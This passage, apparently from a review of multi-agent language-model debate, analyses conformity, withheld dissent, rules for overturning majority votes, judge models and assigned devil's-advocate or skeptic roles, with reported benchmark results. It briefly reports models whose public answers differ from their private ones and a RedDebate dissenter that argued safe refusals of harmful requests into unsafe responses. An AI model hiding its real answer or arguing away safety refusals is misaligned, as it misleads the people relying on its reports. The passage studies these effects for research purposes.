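If c is 0.3, six of the 20 correct models withhold their answer, and three of those six adopt the wrong one. The other 14 state the right answer. Each of the 14 sees only answers that disagree with its own, so it reconsiders and has a 20% chance of ending up wrong. On average, 2.8 of them switch to the wrong answer. But an average of three other models see each of the 14 right answers. Each of those three sees three answers, one of which disagrees with its own, so it reconsiders a third of the time and ends up right in 80% of those cases. On average, 11.2 models therefore switch to the right answer. The minority grows from 20 to 25.4, or by 27%, and keeps growing.

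If c is 0.8, 16 of the 20 members in the minority withhold their answer, and eight of those 16 adopt the wrong one. The other four state the right answer. This group loses 0.8 members and gains 3.2 converts. The minority therefore shrinks to 14.4, and the right answer eventually disappears.

### When discussion helps and when it harms

By Condorcet's theorem, a large group's independent vote goes wrong only if p is below one half, so discussion can improve on it only then. With a positive γ, there are three cases:

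- If p is above one half, the vote is already right and discussion leaves it right.
- If p is below one half and c is below c*, discussion can rescue the group even from a very small correct minority.
- If p is below one half and c is above c*, the size of the minority decides. A large enough minority can still win, while a smaller one dies out.

If γ is negative, reconsidering leads members away from the right answer more often than towards it, so open dissent can break up a correct consensus. With γ = −0.2 and a = 0.5, the correct consensus is stable only if members withhold dissent more than 29% of the time. Encouraging dissent helps only if members' answers tend to improve when they reconsider.

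These results describe large groups, so in a group of three or five, c* indicates a tendency and cannot predict the outcome of a particular debate. The account also leaves out the content of arguments. Still, the case in which a minority dies out resembles a finding in *one axis no brake*, where groups that began mostly wrong on hard questions reached a confident wrong consensus and a correct minority did not prevent this.

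### Estimating the rates from conversations

Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates by asking each model for two answers in every round. One was its public answer. They asked for the other in a separate query, telling the model that nobody in the group would see it.

A round counts as an opportunity to dissent if the model's previous private answer differs from the majority answer it now sees. If a model has 100 such opportunities and publicly sides with the majority in 60 of them, the estimate of c is about 0.6. If its new private answer also matches the majority in 45 of those 60, a is about 0.75. A developer could measure c and a on any task, but estimating γ requires an answer key because it depends on how often private answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, given how much disagreement the model saw. Mansuri and colleagues used a Bayesian method that lets c and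 a vary between tasks and gives a range of plausible values for each rate.

One study tested nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in hiring panels of five. Each panel chose between two candidates, and the better candidate was the one with more positive findings, all weighted equally. A shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Informed panellists also had private notes that brought the count to 5 to 4 in favour of the stronger candidate. The other panellists' notes left the weaker candidate ahead by 4 to 3. Over three rounds, panellists gave recommendations and could share one private note per round, but they could not argue freely.

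Discussion helped less the further c rose above c*, as the theory predicts. The pattern held when Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates on half of the tasks and measured the benefit on the other half. It also appeared on two of three other benchmarks.

In a more direct test with four of the models, the researchers replaced the models' public answers. When they substituted the visible majority's answer every time, the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. Using each model's private answer instead increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they were not hiding any dissent.

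"Withholding" is a misleading name for much of what the method counts. A model that reads new evidence, comes to agree with the majority and says so still counts as withholding, because its previous private answer opposed it. For models that reason before answering, the shared evidence favoured the majority in most of the counted rounds. In such cases the problem may be which evidence the panel has seen. Reasoning models tended to share notes that supported their own choice, whereas GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion despite being weaker.

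Switching off reasoning increased the benefit of discussion in all six models that Mansuri and colleagues tested this way. Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to follow a wrong majority, but those models could answer the questions alone. A model that lacks the information to answer has to get it from the others, so independence is of little use to it.

The equations also underestimate how often groups recover from a wrong majority. Many of the recoveries happened when a private clue was shared and changed the answer, which the equations don't account for. A lone correct model may help more by sharing its evidence than by repeating its vote.

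### Why siding with every minority lowers accuracy

If a debate ends in a split, a different voting rule might still select the minority's answer when it is correct. *Minority Sentinel* (He et al.) looks for such a rule. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered alone and then debated for two rounds. The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits, and choosing its answer in only those cases would raise accuracy by 10 points, the maximum possible gain.

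Siding with every minority would correct 175 answers and turn 511 correct answers wrong, a net loss of 336 out of 1,754, or 19.2 percentage points. In general, if a share s of votes is split and the minority is right in a share m of those splits, reversing them all changes accuracy by s × (2m − 1), so accuracy falls whenever m is below one half.

The table shows the effect on each of the six tests, in percentage points of accuracy.

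| Test | Splits | Minority right | Always side with the minority | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 33 | 42.4% | −5.2 | +5.2 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 115 | 47.0% | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76 | 21.1% | −32.1 | +8.0 |
| Science and mathematics exams (MMLU-STEM) | 236 | 20.8% | −19.0 | +1.2 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76 | 27.6% | −16.2 | +1.4 |
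| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 150 | 14.0% | −32.5 | +0.3 |

These losses may be somewhat overestimated, because He and colleagues count the majority as right whenever the minority is wrong. On a question with several options, both can be wrong, and reversing the vote then doesn't reduce accuracy. Even so, the minority was right in at most half of the splits on each of the six tests.

### Choosing which votes to overturn

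Wrong minorities outnumbered right ones by 2.9 to 1 (511 to 175). A selective rule for overturning majority votes therefore raises accuracy only if it is more than 2.9 times as likely to overturn a vote when the minority is right as when it is wrong.

He et al. first used GPT-4o as a judge, which read the whole debate and chose an answer based on the quality of the reasoning. It made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points. It overturned 40% of the votes where the minority was right and 18.4% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The judge was somewhat able to identify right minorities, but not well enough to make up for how much rarer they were than wrong ones.

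He and colleagues blame blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. That is plausible because language models often make the same mistakes, but the experiment does not isolate this cause. The judge also had to choose an answer every time. It might have done better if it had overturned a vote only when it was very confident, as the trained rule did.

That rule uses a set of decision trees to estimate the probability that the minority is right, based on 22 features of the debate. Ten describe how the debaters behaved, such as whether the lone model kept its answer throughout and how often the debaters endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, and eight come mostly from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. The rule overturns a vote only if the estimated probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 for school mathematics to 0.94 for pronoun puzzles.

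The rule made 39 correct reversals and nine wrong ones, a net gain of 30 answers, or 1.71 points. It was about 13 times as likely to overturn a vote when the minority was right as when it was wrong. But because it was cautious, it left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct. An arithmetic slip is easy to point out in a debate, whereas both sides can sound reasonable on common-sense questions.

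The 1.71-point gain is probably a little optimistic. The trees never scored a debate they had trained on, but He and colleagues chose each test's threshold using the same predictions from which they calculated the gain. The best single threshold for all six tests gained 1.08 points, and they also chose that threshold after seeing the results. A developer would also need debates with known answers to train the rule and set its threshold.

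Checking the disputed step may work better than judging the whole debate. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes a method called AgentAuditor, which compares the evidence at the points where the models' reasoning diverges. On school mathematics, AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65.4% of cases where only a minority had it, while a model judge did so in 6.7%. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor agreed with it 97.3% of the time and the judge did 89.6% of the time, so the judge was more likely to reject a correct majority than to accept a correct minority. The same kind of judge did much better on a set of competition problems, where it recovered 72.7% of the correct minorities.

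*Breaking the Martingale Curse* proposes using another source of evidence, each model's prediction of what the others will answer. A model that answers correctly may also be able to identify the popular mistake and predict that the others will make it, while the models that make the mistake do not predict the disagreement. The method scores these predictions and uses the scores to steer the debate towards the answers of the better forecasters. It relies on correct models being better forecasters than the rest, but a model with an unusual wrong answer might also predict the majority well.

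### Using a minority answer as a warning

A split vote after a debate may not be a good sign that the majority is wrong. The majority was right in 74.5% of splits by He and colleagues' counts, and unanimous groups were right about 74% of the time. This comparison relies on their assumption that one side of every split is right. That must be true on the pronoun puzzles, which have only two options, and the pattern also appears there, with the majority right in 86% of splits and unanimous groups right about 84% of the time.

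Votes taken before any discussion are a better guide, which is why Shu's results favoured running checks first. In *Minority Sentinel*, the debate may have made the models unanimous on many of the most doubtful cases before He and colleagues counted the split votes.

Even a late split gives a checker a second answer to test, which a unanimous error does not. With a perfectly reliable check, someone who tested both answers in all 686 splits would correct 175 mistakes, about one for every four splits. The same effort spent on unanimous answers would reveal about as many errors but would not supply the right answers.

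Without such a check, a lone answer that is right a quarter of the time should not replace the majority's. A lone objection can deserve more weight when the group is deciding whether to approve a program, because in oversight a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are rarely equally harmful. The net gain reported by He and colleagues counts both mistakes equally. If objections were right as often as the minorities in these debates, it would be better to reject a program on one objection alone whenever a wrong approval would do more than 2.9 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

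## Whether telling a model to disagree works

In the debates that He and colleagues studied, the lone model disagreed because it had reached a different answer. A developer can instead tell one model to oppose the others, so that every debate includes an objection even when all the models would otherwise agree.

### What an assigned vote is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. Three models answer independently, and each is right 70% of the time. Two vote for A and one for B. If A is right, the chance of these votes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If B is right, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, the same as after a single vote for A, because the vote for B cancels one of the two votes for A.

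If the third model had instructions to oppose the other two, it would have voted for B whichever answer was right, so its vote would carry no information. The probability that A is right would then depend only on the two votes for A, and would be 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. Anyone who treats the assigned vote as sincere will underestimate the probability that A is right.

Replacing a sincere voter with an assigned dissenter also lowers accuracy. Three sincere voters reach the right answer by majority 78.4% of the time. With one replaced, the other two are both right 49% of the time and split 42% of the time. When they split, the dissenter has no majority to oppose and can only break the tie at random. The group is therefore right 70% of the time, no better than one model alone.

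An assigned dissenter can therefore help only through the arguments or evidence it brings. Suppose the group checks its objection to A, and objections survive the check 60% of the time when A is wrong and 20% of the time when A is right. A is then 64.5% likely to be right if the objection survives and 91.6% likely if it fails. The check is informative, but the group should choose A in both cases. B would be the better choice after an objection survives only if objections were more than 5.4 times (0.49 / 0.09) as likely to survive when A is wrong as when A is right.

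An objection may also prompt the other models to reconsider their answers. Shu found that judges changed many verdicts when simply asked to look again, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the dissenting role from that of a second look. It also has to rule out the effects of extra models, extra text and using a stronger model as the dissenter.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

Organisations assigned people to disagree long before language models existed. Zhu and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from the psychologist Irving Janis, who argued in 1972 that a devil's advocate could reduce conformity in group decisions.

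In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of laboratory studies. In a typical study, people made a decision after reading an expert's recommendation, either on its own or with a critique by a devil's advocate. People made better decisions when they read the critique too.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups that had a devil's advocate, in one of three versions of the role. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any version of the devil's advocate. In a related study, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for their original view.

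These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with a recommendation that nobody had criticised, and Nemeth compared one with a real dissenter. They suggest that an assigned critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. This may not carry over to models, because people can discount a colleague who is obviously playing a part, but a developer can hide the critic's role from the other models. Those models may then take the objection more seriously, but they may also mistake it for a sincere vote.

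### A dissenting answer without an argument

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested the effect of a dissenting answer given without an argument. Each of 23 open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, answered a question alone, then saw the answers of four invented peers and answered again.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models switched from a right answer to their peers' wrong one 22.8% of the time when all four peers agreed. When one of the four gave the right answer, the rate fell to 15.3%. But when that peer gave a different wrong answer, as in the devil's advocate test by Zhu and colleagues, the models kept only 1.5 points more of their right answers than when all four agreed (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 5.4), and 14 of the 23 models kept fewer.

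Three peers supported the main wrong answer in both arrangements, so the difference comes from what the fourth peer said, not from the broken unanimity. Zhu and colleagues had found that such a dissenter clearly helped two models, but those models were smaller. The benefit from a correct peer also contrasts with the null result of Soffer and colleagues, whose ally faced six wrong peers instead of three.

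Hussain and Nielbo also tested the opposite case, in which the model was wrong at first and its peers were right. With four correct peers, models adopted the right answer 59.6% of the time. When a scripted devil's advocate with a wrong answer replaced one of those peers, the rate fell to 55.9%. Across both cases, the devil's advocate did little to protect right answers and made wrong ones slightly harder to correct.

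A developer can instead tell the answering model to resist its peers. The table shows how each approach changed the results on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Approach | Right answers kept when peers are wrong | Right answers adopted when peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| A peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| "Confident, independent expert" persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
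| Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Work through the question step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The three instructions that asked for independence prevented about two useful corrections for every right answer they preserved. A model that has only its own answer and its peers' answers cannot tell which peers to resist, so the instruction makes it resist all of them. Hussain and Nielbo tried to avoid this problem by asking for a specific reason, but that did not work.

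Working step by step gives the model some evidence of its own. It raised the two rates by 7.2 and 9.6 points on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, but made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new questions.

### From opposing sides to assigned starting positions

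Real debates let the dissenter argue. In 2023, Tian Liang and colleagues set one model to argue for an answer and another to disagree, while a judge model managed the exchange and decided. They wanted to prevent what they called degeneration of thought, in which a model confident of its answer stops producing new ideas. Their prompts also set how strongly the debaters should oppose each other, and a moderate level worked best. That comparison between levels of opposition does not show what the same amount of computation would have achieved with none.

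*ChatEval* (2023) gave the models different points of view instead. Its models judged the quality of texts while playing personas such as a critic or a member of the general public. They saw one another's comments but did not have to reach a consensus, and their evaluations were closer to human preferences than a single model's. Giving every model the same role description made the evaluations worse. This is better evidence that different roles help, because the number of models stayed the same. But a persona only suggests what to look for and leaves the model free to reach any verdict.

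Researchers have adopted designs like these faster than they have tested the individual parts. Motger and colleagues conclude that the usual form of group debate became standard by convention rather than through systematic comparison.

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test, in which four copies of a Llama 3 model checked whether a summary was faithful to its source document. Two copies started with the assigned belief that it was faithful, and two that it was not. Each copy saw the document, the summary and the discussion so far, and could change its position. If all four agreed, their verdict stood. If they still disagreed after three rounds, separate adjudicator models decided by majority vote.

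The researchers then repeated the debate with the same four copies but no assigned beliefs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faithful summaries and accuracy on unfaithful ones. The assigned beliefs raised it by 3.5 to 6.6 points on four datasets, for example from 69.1% to 75.1% on summaries of meetings. Without assigned beliefs, debate did about as well as a vote among repeated answers from a single model.

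The gain therefore does not come from using a different model or more copies. It may partly come from longer discussions, because a debate ends when all four copies agree, and copies that start with opposing beliefs probably take longer to agree. The copies also raised more false alarms about faithful summaries, so the method suits a user who minds a missed error more than an unnecessary check.

Koupaee and colleagues explain the gain by noting that a model can often find an error it would otherwise have missed if it is told that the summary is unfaithful. The assigned belief is not evidence about the summary, but the error is, and so is whether a copy later abandons its belief. The researchers classed a summary as ambiguous if no copy had changed its position after three rounds. This method identified ambiguous summaries with a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

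### A model that always rejects the answer

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) used a dissenter whose position is fixed. One model responded to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. A second model, the Devil, rejected the response whether or not it was safe, and a third, the Angel, supported it. The first model read both replies and revised its response, for three rounds in all. A separate safety model then labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

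The table shows the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for two groups of three models. In the last row, a fourth model questioned the debaters' reasoning and asked for evidence.

| Arrangement | Mistral, Llama and Phi | Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no revision | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Three equal debaters | 28.8% | 34.7% |
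| One debater with Devil and Angel | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Three debaters with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |

The Devil and Angel improved on ordinary debate in the first trio but not in the second, where they did barely better than letting each model revise its answer alone. Asad and colleagues did not test the Devil without the Angel, so neither result isolates the effect of forced dissent.

The arrangement with the Devil also turned more safe responses into unsafe ones than any other form of debate. The safe response to a harmful request is often a refusal, and a model that rejects every response will argue against refusals too.

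The questioner did better in both trios. It was GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of the debaters, but the researchers report that a weaker open model in the same role also reduced unsafe responses. Extra samples do not explain the reduction either. When each model in the second trio gave five independent responses, 42.7% were unsafe on average, compared with 28.9% in the debate with a questioner. The researchers did not run either check for the Devil.

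### How much disagreement to ask for

A developer can also tell a model how much to disagree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), two or three debaters saw one another's answers and revised their own. The researchers wrote eight versions of a debater's instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker" that put harmony before accuracy. Even the troublemaker was told only to reason independently and be willing to disagree, so it could still accept a right answer.

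Groups of only highly agreeable debaters did worst, and mixtures of troublemakers and peacemakers did best. The number of models stayed the same, so extra copies do not explain the difference. The advantage of the best mixture is probably overstated, because two debaters with eight settings each can form up to 64 combinations, and the highest score among so many will be partly due to luck. When a judge model made the final decision, changing how agreeable the judge was had little effect.

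A more hostile tone may change what models write without changing their answers, as in Qian's debates on opinion questions. The hostile replies were more critical, since a separate model that read only the text gave the same agreement rating as the debater in 82–92% of cases. But in debates between two models, a debater changed its choice after only 4–5% of turns.

Mansuri and colleagues instead told group members not to withhold dissent, and discussion then improved the group's decisions more. A model given this instruction is supposed to state the view it already has, so its disagreement remains evidence, unlike that of a model told to object regardless of its view.

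### A dissenter that may stay silent

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, designed the Catfish Agent, a dissenter for teams of models that answer medical questions. It follows the specialists' discussion and looks for weak justifications, contradictions and overlooked diagnoses. It can challenge the team mildly or forcefully, depending on how quickly the team is converging, or it can choose not to intervene. A moderator model reads the discussion and makes the final decision.

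With GPT-4o in every role, the system answered 36% of a set of difficult medical exam questions correctly without the Catfish Agent and 50% with it. Adding it only to the moderator's review gave 39%, and adding it only to the team gave 44%. On questions of intermediate difficulty, the specialists let an answer pass without discussion in 17% of cases, down from 62%.

The underlying model stayed the same in this comparison, but the Catfish Agent increased the amount of computation by adding its own messages and the specialists' replies to them. The researchers did not test a version in which an ordinary specialist, or a request to look again, added the same amount of text. Other systems built on GPT-4o also did well on these questions, including one that has no dedicated dissenter and searches automatically for a good sequence of steps, which scored 48%.

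Wang and colleagues also did not report how many right answers the team changed to wrong ones because of the Catfish Agent. The 14-point gain is the number of answers the agent corrected minus the number it made wrong, per hundred. If it corrected 20 and made six wrong, a developer might want to restrain it, but if it corrected 14 and made none wrong, that would be a reason to use it more.

### Skeptics and verifiers

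Several systems from 2026 ask a model to criticise but not to defend a rival answer. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored student essays. An Advocate described only an essay's strengths. A Skeptic then read the essay, the scoring rubric and the Advocate's statement, and described only the weaknesses. Neither proposed a score. A judge model read both statements, compared the essay with examples that people had already scored, and decided the score.

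The version with GPT-5 did well at judging the quality of ideas. In one set of essays, its agreement with human scores was 0.75, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 between two human raters. On conventions such as grammar, its agreement was only 0.19, compared with 0.57 between human raters. Keramati and colleagues credit the example essays with making the scores better calibrated and the debate as a whole, rather than the Skeptic in particular, with improving judgements of higher-level qualities.

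In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) allowed the critic to agree. One copy of Qwen 2.5 72B proposed a score, a second gave evidence, a third linked the evidence to the rubric, and a fourth offered a rebuttal. This critic saw the whole discussion and could argue for a higher score, a lower score or no change. A fifth copy decided the final score.

Discussions that ended in a wrong score more often contained long runs of challenge and response that had little to do with the rubric. The arguing may not have caused the errors, because difficult essays could produce both. Khatri and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to tie each step more closely to the rubric, keeping the number of models and the limit on their replies the same. The share of exactly correct scores rose from 27.8% to 40.3%. But there were only 72 essays, and they used the same ones to find the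 problem and to test the solution. Both versions also included the rebuttal, so the experiment shows the value of better-grounded criticism, but not whether having a critic helps.

The broadest comparison gives less support for assigning roles. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates on tasks that included medicine, finance and programming. They isolated the effect of each design choice by giving the same questions to systems that differed only in that choice. Explicit roles, such as skeptic and verifier, had no detectable effect on how often groups failed. They also did not detectably reduce premature consensus, the problem a skeptic should help with most.

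Access to evidence made a much larger difference. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the models retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. A well-designed role could still help, but the null result for roles in general suggests that a skeptic with no new evidence to consult has little to offer a group that already has the same information.

### The case for a fixed role

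The best argument for a permanent dissenter is that sincere dissent tends to disappear. In Shu's experiment, no judge still objected to any of the majority's errors after three rounds. A model instructed always to object cannot join the consensus, so it must look for a flaw in every answer, including those where all the models made the same mistake. The results of Koupaee and colleagues suggest that such a search can find errors the same models would otherwise overlook.

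But a permanent dissenter objects to right answers as reliably as to wrong ones. As with a rule for overturning votes, it improves accuracy only if its objections succeed much more often against wrong answers than against right ones. If the group is right 75% of the time, objections to wrong answers have to be more than three times as likely to succeed, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times. Members of a more accurate group therefore have to be more selective about which objections they accept.

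Models do not always ignore empty reasons. In one test by Hussain and Nielbo, peers that gave a wrong answer added that it "aligns with the standard interpretation", a reason with no content specific to the question. Conformity still rose slightly, from 22.8% to 24.9% on MMLU. A dissenter that has no real flaw to report must still give some reason, and even an empty one may win some support.

A developer can tell a model to look for flaws without requiring it to object. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could agree with a solution, as could the copy that gave the rebuttal in Khatri and colleagues' system. Because such a critic can agree, its objection is a sign that something may be wrong. But a model that is free to agree may do so too easily, and one that gains from objecting may stop conceding, as both of Kenton and colleagues' critics did during training. An experiment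 to find out which arrangement works best would have to give the same model the same amount of computation under three instructions: object, object only if you find an error, and look again. It would have to count the right answers that became wrong as well as the wrong ones that were corrected.
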